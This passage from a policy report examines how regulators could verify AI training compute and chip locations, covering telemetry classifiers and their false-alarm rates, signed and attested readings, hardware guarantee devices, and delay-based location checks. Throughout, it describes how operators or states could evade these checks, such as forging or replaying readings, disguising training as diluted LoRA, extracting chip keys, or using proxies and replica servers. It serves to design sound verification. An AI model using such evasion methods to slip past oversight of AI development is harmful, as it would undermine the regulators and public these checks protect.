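In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, about 97% of the alarms were correct, but most of their runs were training. If the agreement is working, a verifier should expect undeclared training to be very rare and nearly every alarm to be false.

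A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that runs only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would set off almost 900,000. No inspectorate could investigate that many, and an operator accused that often would soon stop taking the accusations seriously.

The verifier can reduce the number of false alarms by acting only on windows that the forest rates as very likely to be training. At a 1% share of undeclared training, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be correct, even if recall stayed the same. In practice, a stricter cut-off would also lower recall by missing more training.

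### Repeated windows and whole clusters

A large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier doesn't have to decide after 30 seconds. It could raise an alarm only when the classifier flags at least three out of five consecutive windows. If the errors were independent, the false-positive rate would fall from 3.06% to about 0.03%, and recall would rise to almost 100%. If undeclared training made up 1% of the work, 97% of the alarms would then be correct instead of 25%.

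But neighbouring windows come from the same program on the same chip, so a classifier that mistakes a job for training once will probably do so again 30 seconds later. Rahman and Tajdari's windows also overlap, with each sharing half its readings with the next. In the worst case, the classifier gives the same answer for every window of a job, so watching for longer doesn't help and three in four alarms are still false.

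There is evidence that something close to the worst case happens. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 and applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labelled 100% of the prefill windows as training, and the other labelled 2.4%. Using the first, a verifier could watch a prefill server all week and become increasingly certain that it was training. Kimpson notes that the verifier could not have predicted either result from the classifiers themselves.

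The three-in-five rule did much better in Kimpson's own monitor, which compares a chip's current with recordings of the work its operator has declared. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but almost all of that time was idle. The test included less than half an hour of text generation. There were no false alarms in that period, but it was so short that the result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips, so a verifier could not treat each chip as a separate case.

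Training should be easier to recognise from the whole cluster's power draw than from a single chip's. Each training step has to wait for the slowest chip, so thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. If 10,000 chips dip at once, the dip in their combined power is 10,000 times as large as one chip's, while independent random fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only about 100-fold. Small experiments may therefore understate how visible a frontier run would be. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of the training steps changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, compared with the 30% dips of a synchronised cluster.

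They built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data-center power. When the operator was not hiding anything, it detected at least 96% of training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. It needed at least two power readings a second. At one reading a second, the rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study and the default in DCGM, detection fell to 33%. If this holds for real clusters, a regulator should ask for faster power readings, even if the other counters stay at one a second.

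Kimpson and colleagues also have a better way of adding up the evidence than counting flagged windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 windows from a simulated facility that has no large training run, and find the fraction *p* that score at least as high. They then convert this fraction into a factor:

**factor = 1 / (2√p)**

A window that looks more like training than 99% of the comparison windows has a *p* of 0.01 and a factor of 5. An ordinary window, with a *p* of 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at *p* = 0.01 give a product of 3,125, so the alarm would come after 25 minutes. The factors average 1 at an honest facility, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated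 days without a large run, the method raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

The guarantee holds only if the comparison windows resemble the honest work at the site. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a group of servers devoted to prefill, or a large batch of inference such as a bulk evaluation, may have a regular cycle like training's. At such a site the factors would average more than 1, and the product would eventually pass any limit. The verifier would have to collect the comparison windows at the site, during a period when it could be sure that nobody was training. All the cluster-level figures come from a model of power draw. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part of that model themselves, and it has not been checked against real measurements.

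Ordinary records can resolve many alarms with less effort. A flagged group of 16 chips is too small for a frontier training run, and a flagged group of 5,000 should appear in the operator's job schedule and customer accounts. The NVLink and network counters can show whether the flagged chips were exchanging data heavily at the time. This is new evidence, because none of the nine NVML counters measures that traffic directly.

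### Where the line between training and inference blurs

Every window so far has had a correct label, but in reinforcement learning it is unclear what the correct label is. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and a grader scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more computation than adjusting the weights.

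Developers can split reinforcement learning between two groups of chips, one that generates attempts and one that updates the weights. The first group never performs a backward pass or an optimizer update, so a classifier can correctly label its work as inference even though it is part of a training run. Suppose a run uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and three quarters of that goes into generating attempts. A verifier who adds up only the windows labelled as training would count 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of a 10²⁶ threshold, when the run actually used twice the threshold. The once-a-second rhythm may also be missing, because the chips that update the weights may have to wait for new attempts. Rahman and Tajdari don't include reinforcement learning in their list of run types, so their error rates may not apply.

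The monitor can also label work as training when no model is being trained. Kimpson recorded some runs that performed all the computations of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. The monitor flagged every window of these runs. Researchers who study how a model works also compute gradients without changing any weights. An alarm is evidence that a chip performed the kind of computation used in training, but finding out whether a model learned anything requires an investigation.

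A rule could avoid defining training by requiring that a chip do the work its operator declared. Kimpson's monitor is designed to check this. The verifier first records each declared kind of work on the operator's own machine, and then treats anything that looks different as a reason to investigate. The verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden work to set up the monitor, but does need some to test that it still responds.

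The method requires a complete list of declared work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. Recordings also go out of date. With a short set from one text-generation run, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The method could suit a monitored site with a few stable jobs, such as an international agreement might create. It would suit a neocloud badly, because tenants start new programs every hour and the monitor would flag nearly all of them.

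Reinforcement learning remains a problem even when operators declare their workloads. Generating attempts for a training run is inference, so an operator who declares it as inference has described it accurately. It differs from other inference in where the outputs go afterwards, which readings from the chips generating them don't show.

A compute threshold would therefore have to cover all the computation that contributes to a model, including the inference that produces its training data. The developer would declare the chips that generate this data as part of the run, and the operator would list them under the same run identifier as the chips that update the weights. Telemetry might help check the declaration. The generating chips need updated weights as the model improves, and one copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. An ordinary inference service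 has much less reason to reload its model so often, so repeated transfers of that size would be a reason to question the operator. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Kimpson tested this check.

An agreement could also limit the total computation of each large cluster without distinguishing training from other work. That would be much easier to measure, but it would restrict ordinary services along with training, and permission to continue inference might help persuade states to sign. If the concern is automated AI research, even a perfect classifier would not be enough, because a model writing training code for its successor can produce the same readings as one writing payroll software. The rule therefore has to depend on who ordered the work and what it was for.

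## Protecting the readings against forgery

An operator can hide a training run more easily by sending false readings than by disguising the work. Software on the operator's own machines reads today's counters, and whoever administers the machines controls that software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings, or record them during permitted work and resend them during a hidden run. A better classifier would not help, because the data it receives would look exactly like data from permitted work.

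The risk of forgery depends on who is hiding the work. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant from an operator who owns the hardware. The tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system or the machine, so it cannot alter what the cloud company reads. If the cloud company is honest, ordinary telemetry is good enough. An AI developer with its own data center controls everything between the chip and the internet, so its readings need much stronger protection.

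### From the sensor to the verifier

Suppose an operator is secretly training a model on an H100 that draws 650 watts, and wants the verifier to see 100 watts, as if the chip were almost idle. The operator could falsify the reading at any of six steps.

| Step | How the operator could cheat | What would prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the board measures the power | Alter the sensor or its wiring | Seals and inspections |
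| Firmware on the GPU turns the measurement into a counter value | Install altered firmware | Secure boot, which lets the chip run only firmware that an approved party has signed |
| The driver and NVML pass the value to the host | Return an invented value | A signature that the chip adds before the value leaves it |
| The monitoring agent stores the value on the host | Edit or delete it | The same signature, with numbered messages to expose gaps |
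| The host sends the value to the verifier | Send an old reading instead | A fresh random number in each signed message |
| A classifier labels the work | Substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference | Attestation of the classifier, or running it on the verifier's own computers |

One of Rahman and Tajdari's three conditions for a working system is a tamper-resistant read path. The monitoring agent must read the counter values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected area of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise, an operator with administrator rights can return forged values, and monitors can't rely on the classifier's 98.2% accuracy.

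The chip must sign its readings with a key rooted in the hardware. The verifier can then detect an altered number, but a signature alone doesn't prevent replay. The operator could save a week of correctly signed readings while a chip is serving customers and send them later, while the same chip is training. To prevent this, the verifier sends the chip a nonce (a random number used only once) to include in the next message it signs. A saved message would contain the wrong nonce, so the verifier could tell it was old.

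Their remaining condition is secure boot of the monitoring software, including the classifier's weights and the code that prepares its data. This matters most if the classifier runs on the operator's machines. The advantage of running it there is that the detailed readings stay on site. A verifier who receives the readings can run the classifier on its own machines.

The operator could still withhold readings. A signed running total of energy use would limit what the operator could hide, since the verifier could subtract the morning's total from the evening's to get the day's energy use, even if every reading in between was missing. Nvidia's current energy counter is unsuitable because it resets when the driver reloads.

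A signature also can't show that the sensor measured correctly. An outside meter can provide a check. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's reported power with the readings of a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The plug measured the whole computer, so a verifier using this method would have to allow for the other components' power use.

### What Nvidia's attestation covers

Nvidia's attestation already provides part of this protection. In Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, each check has four steps:

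1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them, using a certificate on the chip that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the operator's dashboard.

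The check runs daily or on demand. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation interfaces explains that the detailed result consists of one token for the whole request and another for each device. Each token is a small signed file, so someone other than the operator can confirm that the result came from Nvidia. Intel's attestation service already works similarly, forwarding GPU measurements to Nvidia's service and including the answer in its report. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's cannot produce a result. A verifier who uses this system also has to trust Nvidia's keys and reference values, which a US regulator would probably do more readily than a rival state would.

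This attestation is not available for the H100 or other Hopper chips, although they have some of the necessary hardware. Ansari notes that the H100 has secure boot and keys fused into it at manufacture, and can produce attestation reports. Nvidia might therefore be able to extend the service to Hopper without changing the chip.

A pass shows that a genuine GPU had approved firmware and configuration at the time of the check, but not that the power or activity readings sent since then are true. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, the agent exchanges an account key for a login token when an operator enrols a machine, stores the token on the host and uses it to send later readings. The token identifies the account that sent the data but doesn't show which chip, if any, produced it. The manual doesn't describe the GPU signing the readings, though the GPU may still do so,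 and the agent's public source code could settle the question.

The operator has other ways to interfere. An administrator can stop the agent, disable parts of it or remove the machine's enrolment, after which the agent sends nothing. In the March 2026 version, the readings came from an ordinary database on the host.

These are reasonable choices for software that customers install to watch their own machines, since they have no reason to deceive themselves. The overseas clouds that will have to run it may have a reason to falsify the readings. For export control, a signed identity is valuable even without signed activity readings. But each chip can produce 86,400 one-second readings of a counter between daily attestations, and a regulator who wanted to calculate a training run's computation from them would have to treat them as the operator's own statement and check them against power bills,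 job schedules and customer records.

The obvious improvement would be for the GPU's firmware to include the counters in the measurements it signs. Ansari considers reusing existing counters the cheapest approach to on-chip metering, because the H100 already tracks instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. It is also the weakest of the three designs Ansari compares, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari recommends this approach for domestic regulation with cooperative operators and suggests stronger hardware for international agreements.

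### Measuring without trusting the chip

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU. Their method is to send the GPU a puzzle with fresh random input, check the answer and measure how long it took. A chip that is busy with other work answers more slowly because the puzzle has to share its processing units and memory. They designed four such probes, each for a different part of the chip:

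- *Proof of work.* The GPU searches for an input whose hash, a short code calculated from the input, falls below a target. It has to try many inputs in parallel, and each attempt uses a fixed amount of memory.
- *Verifiable delay function.* The GPU performs a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result. Running more calculations in parallel cannot shorten the chain. This probe is sensitive to work on the GPU's general-purpose cores.
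- *Matrix puzzle.* The GPU multiplies large matrices, which in the experiments had 32,768 rows and columns. The puzzle competes with AI programs for the tensor cores.
- *Memory residency test.* The GPU stores a large block of random data in its own memory and has to calculate a hash from it at unpredictable times. If another program has pushed the block into the host's memory, the answer is late because the data must cross the slower PCIe link.

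Other work delayed the puzzles as expected. On a T4, an older and much smaller Nvidia chip, a language model with seven billion weights delayed the proof of work more than one with 1.1 billion. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzle more. The memory test gave the clearest result. With a 60-gigabyte block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory, and the two sets of timings were easy to tell apart. A model with 72 billion weights took up so much memory that it forced part of the block out, which made the model detectable.

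Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead over ten minutes while the GPU ran language models. The three computational puzzles increased power draw and memory use and noticeably slowed the models' output. The memory test, repeated at random intervals of up to two minutes, had a negligible effect on power and speed. However, it uses 60 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100, so an operator could not run it on a chip that holds a large model.

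The memory test therefore seems best suited to chips that the operator declares idle. A hidden job would have to fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes. If every chip had its own random block, the operator would also need about one spare chip to answer for each busy one. The operator could more easily pass the computational puzzles to another chip. Monfared and colleagues propose a check based on tiny rounding differences, but it identifies only the GPU model, so one H100 could answer for another. A verifier could make such substitution harder by challenging all the chips at once.

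These timings can show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues tested the puzzles alongside language-model inference but did not set detection thresholds or measure error rates. They present the method as supporting evidence, not as proof of what a chip did.

Gargiulo and Kulp's method of recognising training from an H200's electric current also does not rely on the chip's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables and recorded 930 traces of ordinary work. The verifier would own the probe, so the operator could not change the probe's readings by altering the host's software.

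The probe could sample much more slowly with little loss of accuracy. Keeping one reading in 256, or roughly 38,000 a second, lowered accuracy from 97% to about 95%. Even at this rate, a single chip produces 3.3 billion readings a day, compared with fewer than 800,000 from the nine NVML counters. The equipment would probably have to analyse the readings on site and send only the results.

The operator can still try to disguise the work itself. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had been given examples of only the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training. The hardest to detect was diluted LoRA, in which the operator trains a small set of added weights and hides the brief updates among long periods of inference. The classifier detected between 48%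 and 88% of these recordings. Adding a rule to detect the short dip in current during each update raised this to at least 98%.

Disguise also reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of all the weights, across the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report speeds. To finish the same run in the same time, an operator would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chips.

The evidence comes from one GPU and from models with at most 21 billion weights. All the inference recordings were of prefill, with no text generation. Kimpson later found false alarms on prefill, so 97% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy in a real data center.

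The probe also doesn't register steady current, so it can't measure total energy, and the verifier would need an ordinary power meter for that. The main difficulty is access, because inspectors would have to install the probes and protect them from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to stay on site as well. That may be acceptable to an operator who already allows an inspector into the building, but a company that rents out chips in dozens of countries would find it much harder to arrange.

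### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal to combine the detail of on-chip readings with a separate device that the verifier can trust. In Ansari's account, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and monitors all instructions and data going to and from the chip. It could therefore count each operation only once and record a hash of the training data. It could also support a negative claim, such as that the chip did not perform a certain kind of training.

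The guarantee processor would sign and encrypt its records. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret keys and could blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The designers recommend open-source components for the processor so that every party can inspect how it works.

Because one device checks everything, a single flaw in it could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip, and the slowdown could decide whether operators accept it. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

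An alternative design spreads the security across the AI chip itself, in about 10,000 small blocks. Each block tracks an allowance of computation and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they would be exposed across the chip's surface rather than sealed behind one boundary. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attacks.

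### Security against a state

A company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly attack the software, and Ansari thinks properly enforced secure boot and signed firmware could stop such attacks. A state can also alter chips' circuits in a specialised laboratory, but it would have to do this one chip at a time, which is impractical for the thousands of chips in a large training run. The greater danger is that a state inserts a backdoor during design or manufacture, because every chip from that production run would contain it.

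Ansari therefore argues for tamper-evident hardware, which reveals an attack afterwards, as a more realistic standard than tamper-proof hardware. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities for signs of interference. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. If an operator had tampered with 1% of the chips at a large site, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip. Inspectors would notice the tampering only if it were visible, and a backdoor installed at the factory might not be.

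Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more doubtful about relying on the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken leading chip makers' secure enclaves, which are protected processing areas. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues also found that outside specialists rarely test the security of high-performance chips before release. Leading AI chips also lack a separate module devoted only to security, although the experts often recommended one.

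Some of the problems come from using the same chip for AI and for verification. Stronger security can make the chip slower or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would have to trust chips it did not design or manufacture, in buildings the other side controls. Vendors can fix some firmware after the sale, but they usually can't fix the circuits. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

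Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have permanent flaws that let operators bypass them. They don't rule out that existing features are secure enough, or that better ones will follow. They propose building up to six layers of evidence so that an agreement does not depend on any single layer.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
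| On-chip security features | Signed records of what each chip did | Suppliers that one side distrusts, and flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical measurements, with partial repeats of the declared work on trusted chips | Unsolved technical problems and the need for separate trusted clusters |
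| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues place FlexHEG among the network taps, and a current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's would belong with the analog sensors. Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Combining layers helps most when the same deception doesn't work against several of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. A hidden data center could evade both the taps and the sensors because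 it would have neither, but an employee might still report it.

The employee-based layers need little new technology, so they could start first while other mechanisms are developed. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates how close each is to use. Governments and companies can already use cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspection. On-chip metering, FlexHEG and cryptographic proof of training still need research and development, and they are among the mechanisms that an international treaty would need most. In proof of training, a developer saves intermediate versions of a model so that a verifier can repeat parts of the run.

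Ansari based the ratings on published research, not new tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The development times are also estimates. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build on-chip mechanisms, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If the companies began at the end of 2026, on-chip verification would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A treaty that took effect before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, outside sensors and whistleblowers, with the chips' own readings as supporting evidence.

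## Establishing where a chip is

Delay-based location verification narrows down where a chip is by timing how long the chip takes to send a server its signed identity, which doesn't show location by itself. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close to the server. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing.

### From a delay to a distance

The verifier sets up servers at known places, called landmarks. Each check has four steps:

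1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its own key.
3. The host computer passes the signed answer back to the landmark.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

The clock measures the round trip, so only half of the time counts towards the distance:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2**

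Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signals went through fibre. This measured time includes the time the chip spends signing its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the fibre limit.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the formula to real internet delays. Suppose a Japanese company buys a chip and a landmark in Osaka checks its location. If the chip is in Tokyo, the round trip averages 9.33 milliseconds, so at the speed of light in fibre the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. Shanghai is roughly 1,370 km away, so the chip can't be there. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5 milliseconds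 and the limit rises to 4,848 km. That range includes Japan and much of China, so the verifier can't confirm that the chip is still in Japan and has a reason to investigate.

The distance limit depends on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip would be 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. No signal can travel faster than that, but IAPS expects that checks using this limit would often fail to confirm that correctly located chips are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time. Using the speed of light in fibre would confirm more of them, but a determined state could evade that limit with a faster radio or laser link.

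Several landmarks narrow the area because the chip must be inside all of their circles. If two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and each places the chip within 600 km, the circles overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 660 km long. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated outline that builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, suggests about 20 measurements from each landmark. The verifier would keep only the fastest, since congestion can only slow a signal. The outline cites research that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

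### Why a slow answer proves little

An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer or sending it by a longer route, but can't make the answer arrive sooner than a signal could cover the distance. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. IAPS gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. The formula converts 356 milliseconds to a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth.

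Some systems narrow the area by estimating distance from the delays typical of ordinary internet traffic, but this gives up the physical guarantee. An operator can lease a private fibre line that avoids the usual congestion and detours, making the chip seem nearer than it is. IAPS estimates that such a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would rent for $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a smuggling network could probably afford. An operator can also add delay, which in an experiment that IAPS cites moved the estimated location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit for each landmark, after which the verifier treats the chip's location as unconfirmed.

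Even the physical limit on a chip's distance from a landmark holds only if the key stays inside the chip. An operator who extracted the key could install it in a small device beside the landmark, and the device would respond promptly while the real chip was used abroad. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by its hardware quirks instead of a stored key. The prototype recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were small. The landmarks also need protection, because anyone who controls one can report a false delay.

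A chip's location is harder to verify near a border because the differences in response time are small. Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdańsk, a round trip of one millisecond through fibre. A landmark in Gdańsk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip responded within that millisecond, including the time for signing and network equipment delays. A chip in Australia could respond much more slowly and still be shown to be outside restricted countries, which are thousands of kilometres away. IAPS therefore expects a few landmarks to be enough for Australia or South America, while East Asia and Eastern Europe would need about one per major city.

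### Other ways to locate a chip

| Method | What it shows | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed answers | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Extract the key, or stop the chip from answering |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Dummy servers with copied serial numbers |
| Video inspection | The same, without the travel | Staged or AI-generated footage |
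| Return request | A particular chip was close enough to deliver within a day or two | A replica with the right serial number |
| Company certification | What the holder declares | A false statement or forged papers |
| Satellite positioning | The chip's position to within metres | A fake satellite signal |
| Internet address | The network through which the traffic passes | A proxy or virtual private network (VPN) |

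Satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. They are also easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to do it for about $200. Europe's Galileo satellites now send authenticated signals, which could help near borders if operators installed antennas.

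Internet addresses are easy to collect and can produce useful leads. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs at addresses in China through a monitoring tool that their owners had left open to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that Lava called the result "not definitive", since a proxy or VPN could route traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. A smuggler could also use a proxy or VPN to make chips in China appear to be in another country.

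Company certifications cost little, but they depend on the honesty of the company under suspicion. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think checks of shipping papers would catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

Inspectors can be fooled too. In a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China, complete with manufacturer labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspection would be stronger if inspectors switched on a sample of the chips and had each one sign a fresh nonce.

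A return request lets an agency check chips without visiting the site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, pick serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or similar office. If a tenth of a site's chips were missing, 30 requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, consider mail-in inspections not secure enough. Both could be right, depending on how embassy staff check the chips. Staff might accept a good replica if they only read the label, but not if they switched the chip on and checked its key.

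### What it would cost

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared the costs. Feldgoise explained the approach to Tavenner in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed answers met all four criteria. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed answers in any scenario.

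A likely reason is that a network of landmarks costs about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, while inspectors have to travel to every site. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, with the upper figure based on 500 landmarks at $25,000 each. Spread over 100,000 chips, the landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year, less than half a percent of the price of a $30,000 H100. The earlier IAPS paper gave a much lower estimate of a few dozen landmarks at most, at $2,000 to $6,500 a year each after installation.

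CSET's result is good evidence about which method to try first, but weaker evidence about how much smuggling that method would stop. All 10 million scenarios come from one model, so they share any mistake in its design. Feldgoise says that timed answers have serious limitations, that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter, and that inspections would still be useful for following up leads.

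### Nvidia's version and the H100 trial

Nvidia has built a version of this method. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated it as an optional software update. The software estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs. It relies on the chip's confidential-computing functions, which protect data and code from the host and support attestation. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older ones.

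A year later, when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, the Vietnamese news site CafeF described the system in *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, citing The Register. It reported that the software collects network delay, power and temperature readings, signs them all with a certificate that Nvidia builds into each chip, and sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia's own manual doesn't describe the GPU signing these readings. Even if CafeF is right, the chip may be signing a false number if the operator's host measures the delay. A landmark that measures the delay with its own clock avoids this problem.

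Independent developers have also tried the method on H100s. Transformer reports a successful demonstration using Google Cloud Run servers, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmark servers instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. It shows that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but because the chips' owners cooperated, the trial is little evidence of how the method would perform against smugglers or how often it would fail to clear lawful chips.

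Alphabet, Google's parent company, may already track its TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

The industry is more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed location requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae, which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing.

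### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler can hide a chip without faking its location by using a firewall to block the landmark's messages while the chip keeps working. The usual sign of a diverted chip would therefore be a failure to respond. To notice it, the verifier needs a registry of the chips that should respond, with their holders and sites.

Chips also stop answering for many innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing center. The center replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about nine a week. If 500 chips scattered across its servers stopped answering in the same week, hardware failure would be a poor explanation. A network fault could easily cut off thousands at once, but they should all start answering again when the operator repairs it.

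| Explanation | Typical pattern | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Broken chip | One chip or server goes silent while its neighbours answer | Check the repair or disposal record, and ask to see the chip if the numbers are unusual |
| Network fault | A whole site goes silent at once | Try other landmarks for several days, then arrange a video inspection |
| In transit or storage | The chip has never answered, or the holder gave notice | Check shipping and warehouse records, and set a date for the next answer |
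| Air-gapped site, with no internet connection | The operator declared it before installation | Schedule on-site audits in which a sample of chips sign a fresh nonce |
| Resale | The holder reports a sale | Check the buyer, and require an answer from the new site |
| Diversion | Chips go silent without notice and no record accounts for them | Make an unannounced inspection or a return request, then open an investigation |

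Transit is the largest gap in coverage, because a chip can't respond to location checks until someone installs and connects it. A smuggler can therefore divert a shipment on the way without disconnecting any chips. US authorities have covered part of this gap by hiding tracking devices in shipments they consider high-risk, a practice Reuters uncovered and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) describes. A deadline for each chip's first response would cover more of it, since a shipment that never came online would attract attention within weeks.

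Air-gapped sites need a permanent alternative to remote location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits. Operators would have to declare these sites in advance. Otherwise, a smuggler whose chips stopped responding could claim they were at an air-gapped site.

The verifier could also penalize chips that don't respond. The undated *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that chips might slow down or switch off after failed checks, but only once thorough testing has shown that the checks are reliable. Otherwise, a broken network connection could shut down a lawful data center.

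### Who is using the chip

A prompt response from a chip in a permitted country doesn't show who is renting it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The network delay between the GPU and the nearest landmark would be the same in both cases.

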